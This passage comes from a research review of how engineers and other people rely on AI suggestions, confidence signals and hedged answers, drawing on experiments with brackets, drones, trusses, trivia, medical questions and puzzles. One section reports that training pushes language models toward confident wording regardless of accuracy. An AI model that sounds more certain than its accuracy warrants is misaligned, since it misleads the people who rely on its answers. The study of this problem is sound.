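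Following the model on close calls wasn't necessarily bad. In the two-objective experiment, people who followed more of the arbitrary suggestions also tended to choose more accurately when one bracket was better (correlation 0.36). Following a suggestion also does little harm when both options are equally good by the chosen standard, but it would be riskier if that standard omitted something important, such as how easy the bracket is to inspect.

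The third objective may not have caused the change. The two experiments were more than two years apart and used different people and different pairs of brackets. Adding an objective also reduced the number of layers from 21 to 11. The researchers required a gap of at least four layers whenever one bracket was meant to be better, so those pairs may have been further apart, and therefore easier to judge, in the second experiment. When they loosened the definition of a tie, the overuse with two objectives remained, but the results for three objectives became inconclusive.

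### Explanations and a sense of the model's accuracy

The explanation was another bracket that the model would also have suggested, with a graph of its performance. These explanations had no statistically significant effect on whether people followed suggestions or chose the better bracket. Fifteen people said the examples had helped them understand the suggestions, and 14 said they had not.

In the table, the median share of wrong suggestions followed fell from 33% to 17%. Each person saw only six wrong suggestions, so that is a difference of one suggestion and only weak evidence of an effect on error detection. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect.

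These examples were also weak explanations. The researchers chose them at random from the same layer as the suggested bracket, so an example could have a different shape, mass and displacement. One participant complained that the examples had little relation to the part. The result is weak evidence about explanations that give a specific reason an engineer could check, such as a high stress at one bolt hole.

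Participants estimated the model's accuracy well. The true figure was 71%, and their median estimate was 70% in both groups that saw no examples and 60% in the group that did. Four practice rounds with a 75% accurate model may have helped. Most of these participants would have learned little from being shown the model's overall accuracy.

### Choosing AI-generated drones

Engineers using generative design tools often have to choose from many AI designs instead of accepting or rejecting one. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) studied how the way those designs are presented affects the choice. The participants were 156 college students, of whom 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course.

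Each student had to pick the best drone for three jobs, from 2, 8 or 16 options. In one job, for example, a fire department needed a drone to monitor wildfires, with a long hover time and room for at least 10 kg of equipment. Students saw every set of drones in three formats:

- interactive 3D renderings
- performance numbers in a table, with a spider plot that drew each measure along its own spoke
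- renderings and numbers together.

The researchers defined the best drone using a standard ranking method called TOPSIS, which ranks designs by how close they are to an ideal design and how far they are from the worst one. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight) and cost. The performance values came from a flight simulator.

| Options | Random choice | Renderings only | Numbers only | Both |
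|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The table shows the share of responses that picked the best drone. (The published percentages fit 160 responses, four more than the stated number of participants.) The share was highest in all three problems when participants saw only numbers, and adding renderings lowered it. The drop was significant in every problem for the engineering students. For the smaller group of hobbyists, it was significant with 2 and 8 options but not with 16.

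Students also did worse with 8 or 16 options than with 2, even when they had the numbers. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that large sets overloaded them, but the three problems also had different drones and requirements, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why numbers alone did best

The researchers' definition of the best drone partly explains this. They ranked the drones by measures that were in the table or that students could work out from it. The rendering did not affect the ranking, so students who gave weight to appearance could only move away from the "correct" answer or reach it by luck.

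The effect of appearance was especially clear in the problem with two drones. The better drone could hover for 429 seconds rather than 212, could lift 50 kg rather than 27, and cost $657 rather than $845. Nearly everyone chose it when they had only the numbers. But it looked unusual because its propellers were at a different height from its body. Once the rendering was added, 55 of the 155 responses that had favoured it changed to the other drone.

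In the 16-drone problem, the ranking is easier to dispute. The top drone cost $1,584 and could lift 241 kg. A popular alternative cost $646, could lift 66 kg and could hover almost as long. An engineer might well choose the cheaper one for a job that didn't need the extra lift, so not every "wrong" choice was a mistake. Weighting the measures equally also favoured powerful drones, because two of the measures, maximum lift and effective lift, are almost the same.

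The instructions gave students some reason to distrust the numbers. They called the simulator accurate, but also said the designs might not work in real life and asked students to consider factors the AI had not simulated. One student thought a drone had the best statistics but wrote, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Looking at a rendering, a student might notice problems with maintenance, vibration or crosswinds that the simulator missed. Since nobody built and flew the drones, the experiment can't distinguish good engineering judgment from prejudice against odd shapes.

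### The preference for symmetrical designs

Students strongly preferred drones that looked conventional, with a symmetrical layout and all the propellers level with the body. Symmetry seemed to be the most important feature. When they saw only renderings, students chose the best drone far less often than they would have by picking at random, so the drones' appearance misled them.

This happened because all three of the best drones looked unusual. One was asymmetrical, and all had propellers at a different height from the body. If the best drones had looked conventional, the same preference would probably have raised the students' scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that renderings generally make people worse at choosing designs.

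Students gave sensible reasons for preferring symmetrical drones, writing that they would be easier to manufacture, cheaper to maintain and more reliable. But these rules of thumb come largely from designs made by people, and a generative system may produce an asymmetrical design that works well. A reviewer who treats an odd shape as a sign of error would then reject good designs.

An engineer could also accept bad designs. A steel frame designed for the wrong wind load can look ordinary, and a rendering may look the same whether the column bases are fixed or pinned. If reviewers look hardest at strange designs, they may pay less attention to errors like these.

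Xu and colleagues recommend letting designers work from the numbers first and bring in renderings later. This could help if the numbers are reliable. But they treated the simulator's values as correct, so their experiment didn't test whether anyone would notice a wrong one. Engineers might find it easier to question a hover time that is implausible for a drone's size if they can see the drone.

### Trusses and an AI that changes without warning

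Earlier experiments looked at how people respond as they learn how good an AI is. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analysed data from 100 mechanical engineering students who worked on trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars. In each of 30 problems, the student made the next change to a truss, aiming to increase its strength relative to its weight.

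The student first chose a change alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and accepted it or made a different change. A good final choice earned 5 points and a bad one lost 5. After learning the result, the student rated the AI's ability and their own. For half the students, 80% of the AI's suggestions were good in the first 20 problems and 20% in the last 10. The other half had the poor AI first. Nobody told the students that the AI's performance would change.

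Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. According to Nandy and colleagues, this confidence started high, fell quickly with the 20% accurate AI, and stayed stable with the 80% accurate one. Students' confidence in themselves didn't depend on the AI's accuracy at first, but it fell when the accuracy changed, whether the AI got better or worse.

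A reviewer is right to lose confidence in an AI that is usually wrong. This makes her more likely to object to any of its suggestions, but does not necessarily help her identify the good ones. Her confidence may also stay low after the AI improves, so that she keeps rejecting advice that is now mostly correct.

According to the summary, students also often drew wrong conclusions from feedback. This is understandable given the experiment's design. A student who rejected a suggestion and then lost points learned that their own choice was bad, but couldn't tell from that result alone whether the AI's would have been better.

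### Self-confidence and acceptance

The truss results give mixed evidence that low self-confidence leads people to accept bad advice. In the first 20 problems, students with the poor AI tended to accept more suggestions if they were less self-confident. Students with more self-confidence also got better final scores, except in the first few problems. With the good AI, self-confidence was not significantly related to acceptance or score.

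An analysis of individual decisions seems to point the other way. As Nandy and colleagues describe it, lower self-confidence and higher confidence in the AI went with a lower chance of accepting a suggestion. This is surprising, but it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, which compares different students over 20 problems rather than following changes from one decision to the next. Chong and colleagues also tested 34 correlations, so one or two could have been significant by chance.

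How people respond to poor AI advice also depends on the task. In a similar chess study by the same group, poor AI performance lowered people's confidence in themselves, and self-confidence then drove their decisions to accept or reject advice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's poor performance and then rely on its bad guidance. The truss study doesn't clearly show the same cycle, since self-confidence didn't at first change with the AI's accuracy.

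Actual ability was also related to final scores only with the poor AI, where students who made better choices alone scored higher (a correlation of 0.33). It was almost unrelated to how many suggestions they accepted, whichever AI they had.

Most of these students were not very good at the task. Their average unassisted scores over 20 problems were −36 and −34, or about one good choice in three. Accepting every suggestion from the good AI would have scored about +60. People who choose badly alone may have little basis for finding the one suggestion in five that is wrong, and an experienced structural engineer might do much better.

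The published analysis doesn't give separate acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions, so readers can't calculate a catch rate. The experiment recorded each student's own choice before showing the suggestion, so its data could show more than the bracket experiments about when advice changed people's minds.

### Engineers at work

Practising engineers may worry less about wrong AI outputs because they have other ways to catch them. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports interviews with engineers who use generative AI to write software and design computer chips. Seven gave opinions about the AI's accuracy in engineering, but none considered inaccuracy a reason not to use it. *Controlling Context* connects this with existing checks, such as validation and verification in chip design, which account for more than half of the development effort and regularly catch errors.

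In such a workplace, the engineer who first sees an AI output is only one of several safeguards. This is reassuring if the later checks are independent and thorough, but a check that uses the same wrong load or incomplete specification as the AI could still pass a bad design.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that software engineering students supervising generative AI were less confident in their evaluation of an output when they thought it had minor flaws than when they thought it was perfect. Most of the problems they intervened to fix concerned whether the output suited its purpose, not whether it was correct. The confidence result is based on flaws the students perceived, so it doesn't show how many real ones they missed.

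### Has anyone tested displayed uncertainty with engineers?

A limited search found no experiment that showed engineers the same AI designs with different displays of uncertainty and counted the errors they caught. The search did not separately cover AI-generated drawings, calculations, CAD models or building models with known errors, so studies of these may exist.

The closest work builds systems that could be used to test how well engineers judge AI design suggestions. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model discusses possible designs with the designer. The model is given the variance of each performance prediction. Without being prompted, it sometimes described a prediction as reliable because the variance was small, but it did so inconsistently. The paper warns that designers could become overconfident or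 misunderstand, and it leaves better ways of communicating uncertainty to future work.

The bracket task would be a good starting point for an experiment. Researchers could show one group of engineers the suggestions alone, a second group the same suggestions with a general warning on each, and a third group the same suggestions with flags mostly on the wrong ones. They would need many more than the current six wrong suggestions per person, because with six, one extra catch changes a person's catch rate by 17 percentage points. They would also need to tell participants how to weigh the objectives, so that rejecting a "correct" suggestion would clearly be a mistake.

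## How do people respond to confident and hedged AI answers?

People usually accept confident AI answers and are more likely to reject or recheck hedged ones, even when the hedged answers are right. Hedging therefore helps most when the AI hedges mainly on its wrong answers, which a language model won't necessarily do when it drafts a schedule or gives design advice. The experiments on this subject used trivia, medical questions, house prices and insurance costs, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers and planners.

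### Where a confidence signal can come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software can use these probabilities as a confidence score. For example, if a planner asks which month the steel will arrive, the model might give "April" a probability of 0.7 and "May" 0.2.

Token probabilities are harder to use as a confidence score for longer answers. Multiplying the probabilities of five tokens, each at 0.9, gives 0.59, so answers score low just for being long. The score also depends on the exact wording. If "14 March" has a probability of 0.5 and "March 14" has 0.4, the date has a total probability of 0.9, but neither version scores above 0.5. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* that a more useful score would be the chance that the answer is correct.

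Another method is to ask the same question several times. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the answers vary. If seven out of ten give 14 March, the confidence is 70%. Whole schedules are difficult to compare this way, but software can compare particular features. If eight of ten drafts include a weld inspection and two don't, a reviewer has good reason to check it. However, if the model always omits the inspection, all ten drafts will agree and the method will show no uncertainty about the omission. Ensembles of surrogate models fail in the same way when their members share an error.

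The user can also ask the model for a percentage. This is the easiest method in an ordinary chat, but the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The figure may not match the token probability or how often repeated samples agree.

One answer could therefore have a token probability of 0.97, agreement of 70% and a stated confidence of 90%. Only a test on questions with known answers can show which figure is calibrated, or which best separates right answers from wrong ones. In the puzzle study described earlier, GPT-4.1's raw probabilities were far too high.

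### Why the wording need not match the signal

Unless developers add a step that connects a model's wording to a measured confidence, the model may leave out "I think" and write "The beam is adequate" even when repeated samples give different answers. Hedges often come first, so the model may write one before generating the answer it applies to. An instruction such as "be concise" could also remove the hedges without making any answer more likely to be right.

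Training can make this worse. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If its best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores nothing, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and declining would be better. A score based only on the final answer also gives "14 March" and "possibly 14 March" the same credit, so it doesn't teach the model when to hedge.

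Human preferences can also discourage hedging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested one open reward model on short openings to an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while versions trained without it did the opposite.

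The same researchers looked at the human comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. This difference is statistically significant but small, and people may have rejected some hedged answers because they were vague or wrong, so it's weak evidence that people disliked the hedges themselves. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people didn't favour emphatic answers either. Plain statements that expressed neither confidence nor doubt seem to have fared best.

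### Are confidently worded answers more accurate?

Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, the models expressed confidence or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. When the researchers asked them to, they did so in 65%.

Across all the prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The certain answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The wording was slightly informative, but a user who trusted every certain answer would have been wrong almost half the time. Treating the wording as a two-level score gives an AUROC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

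*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) is the most detailed recent measurement. It tested three old models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, on 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten example answers, half certain and half uncertain, to encourage both equally.

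People rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, and a classifier trained on their ratings rated Llama's. The overconfidence rate, or the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, averaged 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

Much of the difference between models reflects their general accuracy, so the table compares strongly worded answers with each model's overall error rate on the exam.

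| Model | English: all answers wrong | English: strongly worded answers wrong | Japanese: all answers wrong | Japanese: strongly worded answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 11.3% | 22.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.3% | 35.6% | 54.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 38.0% | 68.7% | 69.6% |

Strongly worded answers from GPT-4o were modestly more likely to be accurate than its other answers, but strong wording from the Llama models had almost no relation to accuracy. The classifier was about 78% accurate, so mislabelled answers could have hidden a small difference, but probably not a large one.

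All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A more accurate model will have fewer wrong answers among its confident ones, even if its wording is no better at signaling uncertainty. That makes each confident answer safer to accept, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the errors that remain. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* found that training can improve the confidence percentages a model states, but the way it expresses uncertainty in ordinary sentences may not improve too.

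### Do people treat a plain answer as a confident one?

To find out which expressions people rely on, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw each question with only the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and had to decide from that wording whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later.

Participants relied on about 90% of the expressions of certainty and about 10% of the hedges. They also relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. A planner may therefore find an AI-drafted schedule that simply gives "14 March" as reliable as one that describes the date as certain. Missing hedges would then be a serious problem, because the models made plain statements by default.

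Rathi and colleagues gave the same kind of task to three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. On average, people relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time: 66% in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

The effect of hedging also varied by language. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, but the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. They may have read a Japanese hedge as ordinary politeness. If reviewers in several countries use the same tool, a translated hedge could therefore be a weaker warning than the original.

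To combine the models' behaviour with people's, the researchers defined overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = reliance on strong wording × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this was 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese. The average over the four languages was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for the smaller Llama.

These percentages apply only to strongly worded answers. Since 42% of GPT-4o's English answers were strongly worded, the English risk comes to about 3% of all its English answers. The calculation also assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. This was true by design when participants saw only the opening words, but someone who sees the full answer might recognise that it's wrong. The error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so their product is a rough estimate of risk,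 not a count of mistakes people made.

Overreliance risk also doesn't count the correct answers that people don't accept. Out of 100 strongly worded English answers from GPT-4o, the formula implies that people would accept about 59 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, and look up 30 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. Someone who looked up everything would have an overreliance risk of zero but would gain nothing from the AI.

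### Learning from reliable and unreliable hedges

People can learn to use an AI's wording well when the wording is informative and they find out whether each answer was right. In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of the capitals game with the full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Each version had 25 new players.

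In the first version, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. They made the right choice in 97% of all rounds. Players could detect nearly all the errors from the hedge alone, without knowing any geography.

In the second version, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Players accepted 73% of these. The published figures imply that they accepted about 85% of the confidently worded right answers, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. They chose correctly in 76% of the rounds affected by the misleading answers and in only 86% of the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again.

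In a third version, the AI hedged five early answers that were right. Players did worse at first, choosing correctly 66% of the time, but reached 98% once the hedges were reliable. In this game, confident wrong answers had a more lasting effect than hedged right ones.

There are limits to how far the evidence generalizes. The researchers excluded the 20% of participants who performed worst on the task to remove people who weren't trying, but this would also raise the average scores. Planners also wait much longer for feedback than the participants did, and by the time a project finishes they may not remember how the AI worded its forecast.

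### The "I'm not sure, but" experiment

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The 404 participants, recruited online in the United States, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could follow the AI's links or search the internet. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

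They randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw AI answers without hedges. In two others, half of the answers were hedged, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or in general terms, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. They placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong.

| Group | People | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were right |
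|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedging significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedging had smaller effects in the same directions, but they weren't statistically significant.

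However, within each group that saw hedges, accuracy wasn't significantly higher on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. With first-person hedges, it was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones. With general hedges, it was 70.3% and 69.4%. The experiment can therefore show that hedging raised accuracy if we compare people who saw some hedges with people who saw none, and that it made no difference if we compare hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same people.

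An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table converts the results into catch rates and false rejection rates. (The d′ values are rough because they come from the estimated averages.)

| Group | Wording | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | Unhedged | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
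| Same | Hedged | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| General hedges | Unhedged | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 |
| Same | Hedged | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |

First-person hedges made people more willing to reject an answer, but hardly changed how well they told wrong answers from right ones (d′). General hedges also made people reject more wrong answers, but d′ fell because they rejected many more right answers too. This is roughly what one would expect from hedges placed at random.

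People in the first-person group did better than the group without hedges even on unhedged answers. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers. They reported more often reading the links (85.5% against 74.7%) and searching the internet (27.0% against 19.1%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment can't show whether extra checking caused the improvement.

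Hedging reduced the harm from wrong AI answers but didn't remove it. When the AI was wrong, people answering without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for people who saw a first-person hedge. An engineer reviewing the output of a good design tool is in a different position, though, because this AI was wrong unusually often, half the time, and the participants had little medical knowledge.

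### Blaming the data or the model's knowledge

A hedge can also give a reason for the doubt. A schedule assistant might warn that delivery times vary a lot (aleatoric uncertainty) or that it has little data on projects of this type (epistemic uncertainty). The difference should matter to a reviewer, because her own experience can make up for gaps in the model's knowledge but not for random variation.

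In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to AI house-price estimates with different levels of uncertainty. In the first of two experiments, 80 people each estimated the price of 12 houses, saw a price range from an AI, and could then revise their estimate. The ranges varied in width, from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's price. The uncertainty came from the data for half the participants and from the model's limited knowledge for the other half.

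The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that a person moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and changes their guess to $375,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice.

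People relied less on the AI as its range got wider. For someone whose first guess was outside the range, the fitted model predicts that widening it from ±10% to ±60% reduces the weight they give the AI's answer from 0.84 to 0.67 when the uncertainty is in the data, and from 0.82 to 0.57 when it is in the AI's knowledge. The difference between these two drops wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08).

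Relying less on wide ranges was sensible here because the researchers had centred each range away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. A ±60% range, for example, was centred 45% away from the true price. In a real tool, the width of a range may be a much poorer guide to error, as it was for the crash surrogates.

When people's first guess was already inside the AI's range, they moved only about 30% of the way to its centre, however wide the range was. This could be a problem in planning. If a planner expects the steel frame to be finished on 5 April and the AI forecasts 3 March to 18 April, she may think the AI agrees with her. But that range also includes 10 March, and a wider range is more likely to include any guess, good or bad.

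In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices each. Half saw only the overall range, and the other half also saw separate ratings of the two sources, from very low to very high. Showing the ratings made no significant difference to average reliance, which was 0.48 without them and 0.45 with. The group that saw both ratings relied less on the advice as either one increased. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. There was no significant difference between the sources at any level.

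An exploratory comparison found that people rejected advice outright more often when they saw a separate rating of high data uncertainty. The result for uncertainty about the model's knowledge was similar but just missed significance (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues interpret the higher rejection rate as more critical evaluation. But rejecting more advice is only an improvement if the rejected advice was worse than the person's own estimate, which the rejection rate doesn't measure.

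A larger experiment, reported in *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), did find a difference between the sources of uncertainty. In it, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Showing either kind of uncertainty made people rely on the AI less than showing none, and uncertainty from randomness in the data had a larger effect than uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) probably describes the same experiment, since the task and number of people match. It also reports that people trusted the AI more when it showed low uncertainty than when it showed only a prediction. This extra trust is dangerous if the low figure is wrong.

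The two teams' results differ but don't strictly conflict. With 80 people in each experiment, the house-price study could have missed a modest difference, and people may react differently to randomness in insurance costs than in house prices. If people do discount an AI more for randomness than for ignorance, expert reviewers should arguably do the opposite, because they can add the most when the model lacks knowledge that they have. Neither team's main results show whether people noticed the AI's bad predictions.

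### Does hedging prevent overreliance or waste good advice?

Supporters of hedging argue that people accept too many wrong answers because the AI gives them no reason to doubt. The medical experiment supports them on wrong answers. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, a first-person hedge raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 43.6% to 52.0%, and a general hedge raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. A warning should also encourage people to check answers, and they reported using the internet more on answers with a first-person hedge (34.1% against 23.0%).

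Critics reply that hedges make people reject good advice and stop using the tool, and there is evidence for this too. Rejections of right answers rose from 7.8% to 10.8% with first-person hedges and from 5.2% to 16.9% with general ones. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), but general hedges didn't have this effect (3.36). One participant called the AI "very non-committal". The gig drivers described earlier also trusted earnings ranges less when they came with hedged wording.

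Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people reject right and wrong answers at the rates in the first-person group, and consider 100 answers:

| | AI wrong on 50 of 100 | AI wrong on 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers wrong, no hedges | 32 | 13 |
| Final answers wrong, every answer hedged | 29 | 15 |

Hedging every answer helps with the bad AI but slightly hurts with the good one, because the good AI gives many more right answers that people can wrongly reject. At these rates, first-person hedging improves final accuracy only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong, and general hedging only if more than about 43% are. The real thresholds could be quite different, since people would probably reject fewer answers from an AI they knew to be good.

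The calculation also counts every rejected right answer as a mistake, as it was for the yes-or-no questions. In a design office, rejecting a right answer may only lead to an unnecessary recheck. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, hedging every answer would lead people to catch about one more error and reject about three more right answers in every 100. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a needless recheck.

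Much of the disagreement disappears if the hedges fall on the wrong answers. In the capitals game with reliable wording, players rejected nearly all the wrong answers and accepted nearly all the right ones, so avoiding bad advice didn't mean giving up good advice. But reliable placement might have a smaller effect at first. The capitals players had feedback after every round and could learn how much a hedge meant. If first-person hedges had appeared only on the wrong medical answers, and people had reacted to them as they did in the experiment, they would still have accepted 48% of those answers.

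Critics of hedging have a weaker case on long-term credibility. Players who got hedged answers that turned out to be right soon learned to use the AI well, while those who got confident wrong answers were still doing worse many rounds later. However, players who looked up an answer in that game gave up only the chance to earn a point. A planner who has to recheck dozens of correct dates because the AI hedged them all might be less patient.

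## Does showing uncertainty help people find the AI's errors?

Signs of uncertainty can help people find an AI's errors, but in the most direct test, hedges did so reliably only when researchers who knew the right answers placed them. People caught 43% of the errors without hedges and 64% when hedges appeared only on errors. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people caught 50% of the errors but rejected nearly twice as many correct outputs as without hedges. That experiment used a puzzle, and others used photographs, code, exam questions and news claims, so the evidence about design and planning is all indirect.

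### The puzzle experiment

Poelitz and colleagues used recordings of a game in which a person and an AI try to recreate a pattern of four blocks. Only the person sees the target pattern, and only the AI sees the 24 pieces, many of which look alike. The person describes a piece, such as one with "bold diagonal lines on a white background", and the AI, GPT-4.1, places a piece and sends a message about it. In the recordings chosen for the experiment, the person couldn't see the AI's board, and the AI picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

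The participants, 210 adults in the United Kingdom, read the recordings up to one of the AI's messages and took the place of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece and how confident it sounded. They also chose whether to carry on, undo the move, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Carrying on counts as accepting the placement.

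The AI's placements were the same for everyone. The researchers changed only what people could see, with 41 to 43 people in each group:

- The first group saw the AI's original message.
- The description group saw the same message plus a precise description of the piece the AI had placed.
- The targeted-hedge group saw the description, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones.
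- The self-hedge group saw the description and the same expression of doubt, but it appeared wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high.
- The board group saw the original message and the AI's board.

| What people saw | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description and targeted hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
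| Description and self-hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original message and board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

(The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.)

When people saw only the AI's original message, they couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. On average, they rated a placement's likelihood of being correct at 78 out of 100, about twice the AI's real success rate. The AI's messages were often vague, and some repeated the person's instruction, which sounds like agreement but gives a reviewer nothing to check.

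### What the description did

The precise description cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of correct ones unchanged. Yet people rated the AI's apparent confidence at about 86 out of 100 with or without the description. They presumably found the errors by comparing the piece the AI described with the piece they had asked for.

In engineering, a description of the AI's assumptions can expose errors that an uncertainty range leaves out, such as a wrong wind load. If an AI tool lists the wind load it used and its assumption that the column bases are fixed, a reviewer who knows the site can spot a mistake in either.

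### What the targeted hedges added

Adding targeted hedges to the description cut acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points, about as much as the description had. Acceptance of the wrong placements that carried a hedge fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79% to 74%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

The hedges therefore seem to have made people better at telling correct placements from wrong ones, as well as more cautious. The evidence for this improvement is a little weaker than the evidence for the description. The gap between how often people accepted correct and wrong placements grew by 16 points, which was significant after correction for the comparisons on that measure, but not after a stricter correction covering all the measures.

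People still accepted a third of the hedged errors. Every hedged placement was wrong, but people learned this only after the study. In the capitals game, players who saw reliable hedges and got feedback after every round accepted almost none of the hedged answers.

Targeted hedges also worked about as well as showing people the board. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they separated right placements from wrong ones, but with about 42 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who saw the board still rejected about 35% of the correct placements.

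### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

A real tool doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong, so it would have to place hedges using some measure of its own uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues asked the model, in a separate request, for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy (H) is low when one piece has nearly all the probability and high when many pieces share it. H is 0.33 if one piece has 90% and another has 10%, and 3.18 if all 24 are equally likely. The AI hedged whenever H was above 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces. The researchers chose this threshold so that the AI would hedge about as often as it was wrong across all the recordings.

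These hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones, an error rate of 69%. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the placements in these recordings were wrong. On the same recordings, the model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

People accepted hedged placements less often, whether the placements were correct or not. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant. Acceptance of the hedged correct placements fell further, from 87% to 49%, though the researchers didn't test this drop separately.

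Overall, self-hedging was worse than targeted hedging, with a significantly smaller gap (by 27 points) between acceptance of correct and wrong placements. Self-hedging also looked worse than the description with no hedges, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that self-hedging helped, and some reason to suspect that it did harm.

The cost is easier to see with an AI that is usually right. Suppose it makes 20 errors in 100 outputs and people respond at the same rates as in the experiment:

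| What the reviewer sees | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs challenged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 9 | 17 |
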